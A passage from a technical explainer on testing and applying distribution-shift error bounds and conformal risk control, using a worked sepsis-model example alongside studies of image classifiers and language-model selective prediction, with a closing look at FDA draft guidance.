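The analyst cannot tell from the first hospital's data whether the second hospital belongs to the chosen uncertainty set. But if the developers have already moved the model, or a similar one, to other hospitals that have since recorded their diagnoses, the analyst can test the bound there. The analyst computes the bound for each of these hospitals as if the diagnoses were missing, then compares it with the model's actual error rate. Traders call this back-testing when they try a rule on old prices.

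### The protocol

1. Choose past shifts that resemble the coming one, and keep the target labels out of sight.
2. Write down the uncertainty set, its size (or the rule that will give the size), the estimator and the confidence level.
3. Compute the bound from the source's calibration data, using only those facts about the target that the analyst will also have next time, such as unlabelled records.
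4. Measure the target risk from the labels, with its standard error.
5. Record whether the risk exceeded the bound (a violation) and by how much the bound exceeded the risk (the slack).

The analyst needs both records, because a bound of 100% never fails and tells a hospital nothing.

Suppose the analyst chose a KL radius of 0.1 in the five-group example, which gives a bound of 13.9%. Four of the hospitals described earlier can serve as past targets.

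| Past hospital | Risk | Slack | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counted mix (12, 16, 20, 24 and 28%) | 9.2% | 4.7 points | Yes |
| No group E, equal numbers of the rest | 12% | 1.9 points | No, the divergence is 0.22 |
| Source mix, more immune conditions in group B | 14% | −0.1 points | No, the labels changed |
| Source mix, twice the error rate in every group | 20% | −6.1 points | No, the labels changed |

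The bound held at two of the four hospitals, but only the first met the bound's assumptions. At the hospital without group E, the bound held partly by luck, since enough extra patients from group B would have made it fail. It failed at the other two because the labels changed, which the analyst can confirm by comparing error rates within each group. An allowance for conditional shift would address this problem, which a larger radius would hide.

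The third hospital also shows why step 4 requires a standard error. With 1,000 labelled patients, the standard error of a 14% risk is 1.1 points, so the measured rate would fall below 13.9% nearly half the time, and the entry for that hospital should be "undecided".

Testing a bound on one past shift gives very little evidence that it will hold on others. If a recipe has had no violations in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its true violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 95% after one test, 45% after five, 14% after 20 and 5% after 59. Resampling the same pair of hospitals hundreds of times doesn't add independent tests, because it varies the patients but not the shift.

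Labels can also test an assumption that is otherwise out of reach. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) bounds the target error using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The method trains a second model, the critic, to disagree with the first as often as possible on target inputs while agreeing with it on source inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source, and the bound is

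target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + an allowance for sampling.

If we replaced the critic with the true labels, the discrepancy would equal the model's error on the target minus its error on the source, which is the excess risk. The bound therefore relies on the critic finding at least as much discrepancy as the true labels would. We can't check this at a new hospital, where the outcomes are unknown, but at a past one we can compare the critic's discrepancy with the excess risk.

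The critic can also fail because researchers train it on a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements, which is hard to maximise directly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that maximising such a substitute need not maximise disagreement. A critic that finds too little disagreement lowers the bound, which looks like an improvement to anyone who records only the slack.

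### Why a size chosen afterwards proves little

At the hospital with a risk of 14%, an analyst who has seen the result can choose a radius of 0.103 and report a bound of exactly 14%. The analyst could match any risk between 10% and 25% this way, so the match gives no reason to think that a radius of 0.103 will fit the next hospital.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates how large the difference can be. It adds a penalty to the error bound for the possibility that a model trained mostly on calm periods will later be used in a crisis. When the researchers computed the penalty from training data alone, its correlation with the performance gaps that followed was 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.729 when they used the share of crisis periods that actually occurred. So the form of the penalty was reasonable, but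 the training data did not reveal what that share would be. The paper also proves that if the training data contain no crisis, adding more such data cannot remove the penalty.

A back-test can legitimately use facts about the target if the same facts will be available next time. An analyst who always receives unlabelled target records may also estimate the radius from them in the back-test. The wine test described earlier followed this pattern.

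If the radius comes from past shifts, the analyst can test the bound by leaving out one shift at a time. With 20 past hospitals, they set the radius to the largest divergence among 19, test the bound on the twentieth, and repeat for each hospital. The 20 results are not independent, because they share most of their data, but each test uses a hospital that was left out when setting the radius.

### The sepsis model at a second hospital

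The real test closest to the five-group example uses the sepsis model of Subbaswamy and colleagues. In their study, Hospital A ordered the laboratory test for 11% of patients and Hospital B for 23%. The researchers set aside 10,000 encounters at Hospital A for evaluation and used the set described earlier, in which only test ordering may change, given patients' demographics and disease status.

The researchers used the corrected estimator described earlier to estimate the model's accuracy on the worst subpopulation of every size. They also recorded the percentage of patients in each one who had received the test. In the worst subpopulation with a share of 0.39, 23% of patients had received it, the same as at Hospital B, so the researchers used the estimated accuracy at that share as their prediction. The model's accuracy at B was lower than at A and about equal to the prediction, well inside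 the prediction's 95% confidence interval.

This is good evidence that the set captured the right kind of change. A slack of roughly zero is surprising, though, because real shifts seldom come near the worst case. One explanation is that this worst case was not very unusual and was close to a hospital testing about twice as many people. At a share of 0.39, no kind of patient can become more than 2.6 times as common, so the ordering rate could have risen to 28% at most. It rose to 23%, so the worst subpopulation contained about four fifths of all the tested patients.

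The choice of 0.39 depended on Hospital B's ordering rate but not on its diagnoses. The test therefore supports choosing the share this way at hospitals that know their ordering rate, which most could get from their records. It doesn't support using 0.39, or any other share, at a hospital whose rate is unknown.

Even with the rate known, the share could have been chosen by other rules. If Hospital B tested every kind of patient 2.1 times as often as A, it would already belong to the set with a share of 0.48. The worst-case accuracy is higher at that share, so the prediction would have been a stronger claim, but it might have failed, since the accuracy at B roughly equalled the prediction at 0.39. A protocol written in advance would have settled which rule to use.

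High accuracy is also easy to achieve here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis. A model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and on every subpopulation with the same rate of disease. The test therefore provides little evidence about how many cases of sepsis the model would miss.

Subbaswamy and colleagues made two further comparisons on Hospital A's data. A second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering, did better than the conventional one on small worst-case subpopulations, and the difference was significant at shares of 0.1 or less. The conventional model beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score for spotting patients who are getting worse, on the conventional model's own worst subpopulations of every size. These results are useful to a reviewer, but they predict how the models would perform at other hospitals without testing them there.

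### Choosing between models: warfarin and satellite images

A bound can be too loose to give a credible error rate but still rank models correctly. Li and colleagues studied this use of bounds for ranking in two experiments.

The first concerned warfarin, whose right dose can differ by a factor of ten between patients. The data covered 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the dose by trial and error. Earlier work had found that a linear model predicted the dose at least as well on average as more complicated models, and Li and colleagues asked whether this also held for the worst subpopulations. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a version that shrinks the coefficients), boosted trees and random forests, and let every recorded attribute shift. The linear model did about as well as the others on subpopulations of every size, down to 5% of the population. At 5%, all four models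 did badly, with losses up to six times the average.

They concluded that the linear model was a sound choice. That may be right, but they did not confirm it on a later group of patients, so the experiment applies the method without back-testing it. The estimates also depend on a regression over all the attributes, which carries the risk of understatement described earlier, and the worst 5% of the data is only about 240 patients.

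The second experiment did have later data. The researchers tested four models that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, such as airports or farms. They evaluated the models on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, then on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the models were pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The loss was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

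| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 | Loss 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa 2016–18 | Loss in Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, the models had nearly the same accuracy, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations shrank. The researchers defined these subpopulations by facts about each image, such as its location and cloud cover. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was the best model by every measure in the table. Its advantage over DenseNet IRM was small for the average loss, 2.84 against 2.94, but large in Africa, where all four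 models were least accurate. A method that looks for subpopulations where a model does badly ought to help most in such a region.

This result calls for some caution because, with four candidates, a random pick would have been right one time in four. Earlier work had also reported that CLIP-based models did well on this dataset, so the winner was not a surprise. The comparison tested the ranking of the models but not the level of the bound, since nobody fixed a share in advance and checked that the later loss stayed below the worst case for that share.

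When Li and colleagues also let the mix of land uses shift, the worst-case losses were much higher for every model. A user who expected that mix to change would have had a much weaker guarantee.

### Corrupted images and the price of a guarantee

Long and colleagues compared several ways of allowing for a shift on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions to the ImageNet test images. They used Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. For each image, a classifier produced a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. In each of 200 trials, they drew 1,000 clean images for calibration and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000.

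Every method sets a threshold on a score between 0 and 1, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. Without a shift, the threshold is the value that 90% of the calibration scores fall below. One kind of limit used to allow for a shift is that no score moves by more than 0.008. Another is that scores move by at most 0.002, except for 2% of the images, which may change in any way. The second is a Lévy–Prokhorov limit, which combines the Wasserstein and total variation limits described earlier.

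Some of the methods reach 90% on average over possible calibration samples. Others are designed to reach it for at least 90% of the samples an analyst might draw, so they need an extra allowance for sampling error, which can be a higher-ranked calibration score or a fixed margin added to the threshold. These are the results for the mildest motion blur.

| Allowance for the shift | Allowance for sampling | Average coverage | Samples reaching 90% | Median set size | Samples with useless sets |
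|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 labels | 0% |
| Scores move by 0.008 | Higher rank | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Scores move by 0.008 | Fixed margin | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Scores move by 0.002, 2% of images change freely | For the average only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| The same | Higher rank | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| The same | Fixed margin | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

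A set is useless if it contains all 1,000 labels, which happens when the threshold exceeds 1. In the last row, a third of the calibration samples gave useless sets, which always include the true label, so the high coverage there is partly misleading.

The method in the fifth row met the stronger guarantee at the two mildest levels of all three corruptions. At higher levels the shift exceeded the allowance, and every method got worse. With no allowance, coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe. The method in the last row declined most slowly. At the highest level it still reached 90% coverage for about 40% of the samples, but again by returning every label.

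The researchers chose 0.002 and 2% so that the method in the fourth row would reach 90% average coverage at the mildest level. It therefore succeeded at that level by design, and only its results at the other levels test how well it works.

The allowance for sampling error also contributed to the result in the fifth row. With 1,000 calibration images, it raises the rank of the threshold by √(ln 10 / 2,000), or 3.4 percentage points, from about the 92nd percentile to the 95th. With a typical sample, most of that allowance is spare and can absorb some of the shift. With 100,000 calibration images, the allowance would be only 0.3 points, and the method might have failed at the second level.

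A driving experiment in the same paper shows even more clearly how much the result depends on the size chosen for the allowance. A simple model predicted where a car would be in six seconds by assuming that it kept its speed and direction. The researchers calibrated a safety radius on cars driving straight ahead and tested it on cars that were turning. The ordinary radius of 20.3 metres contained only 66.9% of the turning cars. Several allowances restored 90% coverage on average, and those that only just did so gave radii of 30 to 31 metres, because 90% of the turning cars ended up within 29.7 metres of their predicted position. To pick the right allowance in advance, an analyst would already need to know roughly how large the model's errors on turning cars are.

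The same data include a shift that did almost no harm. For cars, the distance that covered 90% of errors was 23.9 metres in Boston and 23.7 metres in Singapore. A back-test between the two cities would have passed with no allowance, and would not have revealed the problem with turning cars.

### Language models moved between datasets

In 2026, several groups tested what happens when a language model's confidence threshold is set on one dataset and used on another. The model answers only when its confidence meets the threshold, which the groups chose using labelled source data to keep the error rate among its answers below a target. Most of these thresholds included no allowance for a shift between datasets. The experiments therefore show how often a guarantee fails without an allowance and how large an allowance it would have needed, but not whether worst-case bounds hold.

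Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested 16 transfers of thresholds with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Some transfers were for finding names in text, and moved thresholds from news articles to social media or Wikipedia. The others moved thresholds from trivia questions to questions that people had typed into Google. The target was an error rate of 10% among the answers.

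| Transfer | Error rate if the model always answers | Least possible abstention | Transfers that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media | 40–53% | 33–48% | 5 of 6 |
| News to Wikipedia | 43–63% | 37–59% | 5 of 6 |
| Trivia to Google questions | 75–84% | 72–82% | 4 of 4 |

In the two transfers that met the target, the models answered almost nothing. The third column follows from simple arithmetic. If the model answers a share p of cases with an error rate of at most α, and errs on every case it declines, its overall error rate μ is at most αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

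share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With μ = 40% and α = 10%, the model must decline at least a third of cases, however good its confidence scores are.

Kotte also tried a threshold that adjusts as the results of past answers come in. It also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven adjustment speeds. With this threshold, one model declined 92% of the Wikipedia cases and still had an error rate of 19% on the rest. A monitor given the true answer to every case, including those the model declined, had no violations in the 16 transfers, but a hospital without diagnoses could not run it.

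Failures were much rarer without a shift. Of the thresholds that Kotte certified with the standard bound, only 1 in 261 missed its target on new cases from the same dataset. But this comparison overstates the effect of the shift, because hardly any threshold for these tasks could be certified at 10% even on the source. Many of the 14 failures would probably have occurred on the source data too.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner case in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They set thresholds on science questions divided equally into easy, medium and hard, then raised the share of hard questions to 50% and cut the share of easy ones to 17%. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials, up from 11% without the shift. The average error rate was still 9.9%, so most of the violations must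 have been small.

They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have made the result partly circular. When they used another model's confidence instead, the figure fell to 31%. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty brought it to 2% or less with either definition.

This shift is modest compared with those in the earlier sections. Its density ratios are 1.5 for hard questions, 1 for medium ones and 0.5 for easy ones, so a set allowing ratios from 0.5 to 2 would have included it. A threshold chosen for that set should have kept the error within the bound, though with fewer questions answered, but the researchers did not test one.

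An average can also hide violations. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules for when a model should decline to answer, using 27 combinations of shifted environment and random seed. An ordinary conformal rule exceeded the 10% target error rate in 9 of them. A stricter rule, which certified the error rate on its calibration data, exceeded the target in 3, although its average error rate was 4.7%. Those three failures occurred once per seed, which suggests that the same environment failed each time. If so, the 27 tests amount to about nine independent ones. The stricter rule answered 55.9% of cases, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary one. In a further test with the correct option removed, every answer was wrong, but the stricter rule still answered about half the time.

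The direction of a transfer also matters, so testing only one direction can mislead. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, a 2026 paper on certifying the first steps of a model's written reasoning, aimed for at most 5% of certified passages to contain an error. A threshold set on arithmetic problems gave an error rate of 14.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A threshold set on GSM8K gave 5.1% on arithmetic.

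Failures like these can help set the size of a worst-case bound. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B's error rate among its answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A covariate-shift bound would not apply, since no calibration input contained the new prompt, but a bound over a set of distributions around the calibration loss distribution could. Wrong answers became 2.8 times as common, so the set would have to allow a density ratio of at least 2.8. Capping the ratio at 2 would have given a bound of 14.6%, well below the observed 20.3%. A developer who expects prompts to change could start with 2.8 as a minimum, though it comes from only one model and one change of wording.

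Recalibrating on labeled examples with the new prompt fixed most of these failures. The error rate fell to 6.7%, while the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Salem and colleagues also measured how many labels a new dataset requires, by moving Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with many subjects, to the science questions. The table shows the share of questions the model could answer with a threshold set only on labels from the new dataset.

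| Labelled target examples | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

With no target labels, the old threshold let the model answer 28.8% of questions. With 500, it answered as many as it did without any shift. With 25 labels it answered none, because even if all 25 answers are correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 11.3%, and it takes 29 correct answers to bring that limit below 10%. Adding the old dataset's labels to the 500 target labels did not help, and the model answered only 41.7% of questions. In a transfer from Google questions to trivia, even 500 target labels were not enough to let the models answer any questions.

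## Turning the bound into a deployment decision

Suppose the second hospital will use the sepsis model only if the model misdiagnoses at most 12% of its patients. In the five-group example, the decision depends on what the hospital is willing to assume.

| Assumption about the second hospital | Bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient mix as the first | 10% | Yes |
| Density ratio between 0.5 and 2 | 15.1% | No |
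| The same, and w0 ranks the groups correctly | 10.5% | Yes |

All three rows use the same model, data and limit. Anyone who approves the model because of the third row is relying on the ranking, so they should state it and explain why they believe it.

An analyst can defend an assumption by looking for a plausible hospital that breaks it. The earlier hospital with 40% of its patients in group B has density ratios between 0.5 and 2 and a risk of 13.75%, so only the ranking excludes it. If 160 of the second hospital's 1,000 unlabelled records come from group B, the analyst can rule out a share of 40%, because the standard error of the observed 16% is about 1.2 points. With whole medical records, the analyst has only the earlier binned check and whatever doctors know about the two hospitals.

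Sampling error can also change the decision. With 1,000 calibration patients, the standard error of the 10.5% is about one percentage point, treating the worst-case weights as fixed. The 95% upper limit is then about 12.2%, so the model narrowly fails. With 10,000 patients, the upper limit is 11.0%, so the model passes.

The model's true risk can be below 12% even when the bound is above it. With the patient mix counted earlier, the risk is 9.2%, but the bound without the ranking is 15.1%. A hospital that insists on the wider set would reject a model that meets its limit. Whether that is sensible depends on how well its doctors diagnose sepsis without the model.

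### A short form for reporting a bound

A reader can check a bound only if the analyst reports everything it depends on. The form below lists this information for the example, using invented details about earlier hospitals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | 1 for a wrong sepsis diagnosis, 0 for a right one |
| Source | First hospital, 10,000 calibration patients |
| Target | Second hospital, 1,000 records without diagnoses |
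| What may change | The patient mix, but not the rate of sepsis within a group |
| Uncertainty set | Density ratio from 0.5 to 2, never falling as w0 rises |
| Origin of the size | Widest range of ratios at 19 earlier hospitals |
| Bound | 10.5%, or 15.1% without the ranking |
| Confidence level | 95% upper limit of 11.0%, for calibration sampling only |
| Back-test | Held at 18 of the 19 hospitals; at the other, errors in group B had risen |

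The second figure for the bound is for readers who don't accept the ranking. The back-test offers limited reassurance, because even if its 19 tests were independent, one violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 23%.

### Tuning the model

Many models have a setting that makes them more cautious, so a hospital can adjust a model instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the first hospital also has a model that predicts an interval for the length of each patient's stay. Its 90% intervals miss the true length in the five groups at the same rates as before, from 6% in group A to 2% in group E. The second hospital wants the intervals to miss for at most 10% of its patients.

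Gui and colleagues lower the nominal miss rate by the estimated excess. If α is the limit and Δ̂(α) is the estimated worst-case excess risk of intervals built for α, they build intervals for a miss rate of

α̃ = max{0, α − Δ̂(α)}.

With a density ratio from 0.5 to 2, the excess is 5.1 points, so the hospital would use 95.1% intervals. If it trusts the ranking, the excess is 0.5 points and 90.5% intervals are enough. When the excess is larger than the limit, α̃ is zero and the intervals must include every possible value.

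The rule relies on a monotone loss, meaning one that cannot rise as the setting becomes more cautious. A wider interval never misses a value that a narrower one contains, so each patient's chance of a miss can only fall. Gui and colleagues then argue that

target risk ≤ α̃ + Δ(α̃) ≤ α̃ + Δ(α) ≈ α.

The second inequality requires the excess risk to stay the same or fall as the intervals widen. This does not follow from the monotone loss, although the paper says it does. Reweighting cannot change a miss rate of 100%, so intervals that always miss have no excess risk, but somewhat wider intervals can have some.

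The same problem can occur near the limit. Suppose 90% intervals miss 12% of patients in each of groups A to D and 2% in group E. The worst-case risk is one point above the limit, so the rule gives 91% intervals. If the extra width helps only group D, whose miss rate falls to 7%, the worst-case risk is half of the 9% overall miss rate plus half of the 12% rate in groups A to C, or 10.5%, which is still above the limit.

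The analyst can fix this by lowering the nominal rate in steps, recomputing the excess each time, until the source risk plus the excess is at most 10%. This works because the worst-case risk, unlike the excess, never rises as the intervals widen. Gui and colleagues describe the choice this way in their introduction. Their shortcut is still safe in some cases. With raw losses and a density ratio from 0.5 to 2, for example, the excess depends only on the overall miss rate and rises with it until that rate reaches a third.

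### Choosing a setting from a finite sample

If an analyst picks the most useful setting whose measured risk is within the limit, its true risk will often be above the limit. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how often this happens for models that make quick yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to allow a message. They tried six limits on 47 combinations of model and dataset, with no shift between calibration and test data. Thresholds chosen by measured risk exceeded the limit on the test data in 51.7% of the cases where that risk could be calculated. Thresholds that took the model's stated probabilities at face value exceeded it in 42%.

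A method called *Learn Then Test* exceeded it in only 7.8%. It works as follows.

1. Put the candidate thresholds in order, usually from strict to permissive, without looking at the calibration data.
2. For the first threshold, count the N calibration cases it accepts and the K errors among them.
3. Compute the probability of K or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α, which is Σ C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)^(N−k), summed over k from 0 to K.
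4. If this probability is at most δ, the accepted chance of failure, certify the threshold and go on to the next. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the most permissive certified threshold. If there is none, do not deploy the model.

The analyst doesn't have to divide δ among the candidate thresholds, because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test. However, the procedure often certifies none of them. With a limit of 5%, Messoudi and Mansar obtained a threshold in only 10 of the 47 combinations.

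*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends Learn Then Test to a changed mix of inputs by weighting each calibration loss by its density ratio. In simulated fraud detection and in image classification, weighting gave less conservative results than rejection sampling, which discards calibration cases at random until the rest resemble the target. This may be because weighting leaves a larger effective sample. In the hospital example, with the counted patient mix, rejection sampling would keep about 714 of 1,000 calibration patients, whereas weighting gives an effective sample size of 926.

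Weighting also works with *conformal risk control*, a simpler method that keeps the expected loss within a limit. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out two weaknesses of this combination. Its guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from any one sample may be unsafe, and it requires a known density ratio. The method of Almeida and colleagues addresses the first weakness. However, *Certify or Refuse* notes that when the weights are estimated, this method assumes they reach a certain accuracy, so an analyst who doubts the weights still needs a worst-case set.

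Some losses are not monotone. If a hospital counts both missed cases of sepsis and false alarms, a lower alarm threshold reduces one and increases the other. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that with m candidate settings, n calibration cases and a loss of at most 1, conformal risk control can exceed its target by at most

√( log(2m) / 2n ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n log(2m)) )

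on average, provided that the last setting is itself within the target. For 100 settings, this is 5.6 points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. To stay within 12%, the hospital would therefore have to aim for 6.4% or 10.2%. If it also reweights for a shift with known density ratios of up to 2, the allowance doubles, and with 10,000 cases it would have to aim for about 8.4%.

Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that an excess of this order occurs for some distributions, so a better proof could not remove it. They tested the correction on a model that finds objects in photographs, using 2,500 images and 200 settings. The share of trials in which the test risk exceeded the target fell from about 48% to 1%, while the average number of objects reported per image rose from 5.1 to 8.7.

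### Declining to answer

A model can also leave some cases to a doctor. If the sepsis model declines every patient in group B, its error rate on the rest of the first hospital's patients is 6.25%. With density ratios from 0.5 to 2, the worst case has twice the usual share of group D and half the usual shares of A, C and E. The error rate among the model's answers is then

(2 × 13% + 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2%) / 3.5 = 9.1%.

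This is within the 12% limit even without the ranking. But the model now leaves a fifth of the first hospital's patients to doctors, and it could leave up to 40% at the second if group B were twice as common there. The hospital should set a minimum for the share of patients the model answers as well as a maximum for its errors, because a model that answers almost nobody can meet any error limit.

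Guaranteeing both the error limit and the minimum share of answers takes a lot of data. *Certify or Refuse* proves that the error limit requires labelled source data and the minimum share requires unlabelled target data, so extra data of one kind can't make up for a lack of the other. Its method certified a threshold in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it was given the exact density ratios, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. A worst-case method from distributionally robust optimisation certified none. None of these methods had a statistically significant violation, whereas simply plugging in estimated weights led to significant violations in 662 settings. If the hospital also requires a high share of answers, it should therefore expect a worst-case set with few restrictions to rule out deployment.

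*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives each new case a score, called an e-value, and uses it to decide whether the model should answer. The product of the score and the loss averages at most 1 over the target population. If the model answers only when the score is at least 1/α, the loss from its answers, averaged over all the cases it receives, is at most α. The method again needs the density ratio to weight the calibration cases.

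In the language model experiments in *SHIFT-JEV*, stricter thresholds led to fewer violations of the target error rate, but also fewer answers. One rule used a threshold certified on ordinary data and switched to a stricter one only for inputs that looked unfamiliar. With a 10% target, the larger model answered 60.1% of shifted cases under this rule and exceeded the target in 6 of 27 tests. Applying the stricter of two certified thresholds to every case reduced these figures to 52.7% and 2 tests. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs confirmation. With a 5% target, the first rule had no violations, but the model answered only 1.4% of shifted cases.

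### Buying target labels

The second hospital could have experts diagnose a random sample of its own patients instead of arguing about the uncertainty set. The table shows how many labels would bring a one-sided 95% limit on the error down to the required level.

| Required limit | Error rate observed in the sample | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | about 610 |
| 12% | 9.2% | about 290 |
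| 12% | none | 24 |
| 5% | none | 59 |

The first two rows use the normal approximation. For 610 labels and an observed rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.2 points, and 1.645 times that is 2 points. The last two rows use the earlier limit for a run of tests without a violation. Messoudi and Mansar write it as the number of labels needed for a limit of α with a failure probability of δ:

n = ⌈ log δ / log(1 − α) ⌉.

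If the model's true error rate is 10%, a sample of 610 labels will show an error rate above 10% about half the time. The limit will then be above 12%, and the model will fail. The hospital needs about 1,450 labels for a four-in-five chance of passing. The model could also pass with only 24 labels if it got every patient right, but a model with a 10% error rate has only an 8% chance of that.

Even 1,450 labels may cost less than the bound, which needed 10,000 calibration patients to reach an upper limit of 11.0% and depends on the ranking. Random target labels require no ranking or density ratio, account for a conditional shift, and measure the model's actual risk at the hospital instead of a worst case. They are the better choice when the hospital can randomly sample the patients it will treat and experts can diagnose them soon at a reasonable cost.

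The first hospital in the sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues saw about 190 emergency patients a day. A similar hospital could run the model for three or four days without showing doctors its predictions, then compare them with the final diagnoses of 610 patients. This would be a stronger test than any bound in the table at the start of this section.

Collecting enough cases of a rare outcome takes much longer. Only 2.1% of those patients had sepsis, so the hospital would need about five months to collect 610 labelled sepsis cases and estimate how often the model misses them. Other outcomes, such as five-year survival, are known too late to inform the decision. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital that has not opened has no patients to label. A developer with hundreds of customers may be unable to collect a sample at each one. A bound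 is most useful in these situations, and for deciding which hospitals are worth a trial.

A hospital that can label only a few patients should choose them from the group where a failure of the covariate shift assumption would affect the bound most, which is group B in the example. With 100 labelled patients from that group, the standard error of its error rate is about 4 points, small enough to distinguish the 25% found at the first hospital from the 45% at the earlier hospital with more immune conditions. This sample tests the assumption in group B but can't give the overall risk.

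### When the bound is above the limit

If the bound is above 12% and the hospital can't get enough labels, it can still leave group B to doctors or use the model only while group B makes up no more than 30% of patients. With the second option, the risk is at most 11.9% as long as the other four groups remain equally common. The hospital can check both conditions without diagnoses.

The hospital can also introduce the model in stages, first in a background trial, then in one ward, then across the whole hospital. Each stage produces labels for the next decision. With four planned checks, the hospital has to divide its 5% failure probability among them, as it would for several candidate models. It would then need about 1,130 labels instead of 610 to show at any one check that an observed error rate of 10% is within the limit. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives guarantees that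 hold at every sample size at once, so the hospital would not have to fix the number of checks. For covariate shift, however, its bounds are for a sample size chosen in advance.

Once doctors see the predictions, the model can affect the data, because they may order more tests for patients it flags or treat them before sepsis develops. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) studies this feedback in systems that developers update in rounds, where each version influences the data available for the next. Its guarantees apply with high probability to the particular calibration set, and the risk-control part also works for ordinary covariate shift. A background trial avoids the feedback because doctors don't see the predictions, so it can't show how the model will perform once they respond to it.

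After deployment, the hospital can watch for shifts, but different monitors detect different ones. *SHIFT-JEV* gave language models streams of 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 shifted ones. In each case the model chose from a list of options. The table shows how often three monitors raised an alarm for the larger model.

| What the monitor tracks | New subject area | Requests that fit no option | Different frequencies of right answers | Altered option lists | False alarms |
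|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 97% | 94% | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| Distance of inputs from earlier data | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Frequencies of predicted answers | 94% | 98% | 99% | 64% | 10% |

The first two monitors miss a change in how common each correct answer is, because each input still looks ordinary. The five-group example is similar, since every patient belongs to a known group and only the groups' shares change. A hospital that checks only whether individual patients look unusual would miss such changes, so it should also track the shares of patient groups and of predicted diagnoses. An alarm does not prove harm, since in this experiment changing how common each correct answer was hardly affected the larger model's accuracy.

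The researchers also switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On difficult exam questions, the share of streams in which errors exceeded 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests that often matched none of the options, the switch made the smaller model answer fewer cases, and the share of streams over the target rose from 20% to 38%. A hospital should therefore plan how to suspend the model as well as how to make it more cautious.

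The hospital can reliably detect a change in the labels given the inputs only from new diagnoses, and it may detect the change too late if it checks only a small share of cases. It should decide in advance how many diagnoses it will check each week and what error rate would make it stop using the model.

### What the American regulator asks for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for medical devices that use AI. It recommends validation data that sufficiently represent the device's intended population. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the manufacturer should not give developers access to the test data. The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate for judging whether the data are representative, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse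 US sites may be appropriate.

Manufacturers should also report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by patient characteristics, site and equipment. If they use foreign data, they should explain how the patients, the disease and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The recommendations are not binding, and the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for fiscal year 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a separate discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

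A bound computed from the first hospital's data would not meet these recommendations on its own. The FDA recommends measuring performance on patients who represent the intended population, but the bound relies instead on an assumption about how the populations differ. The bound also uses data from only one site.

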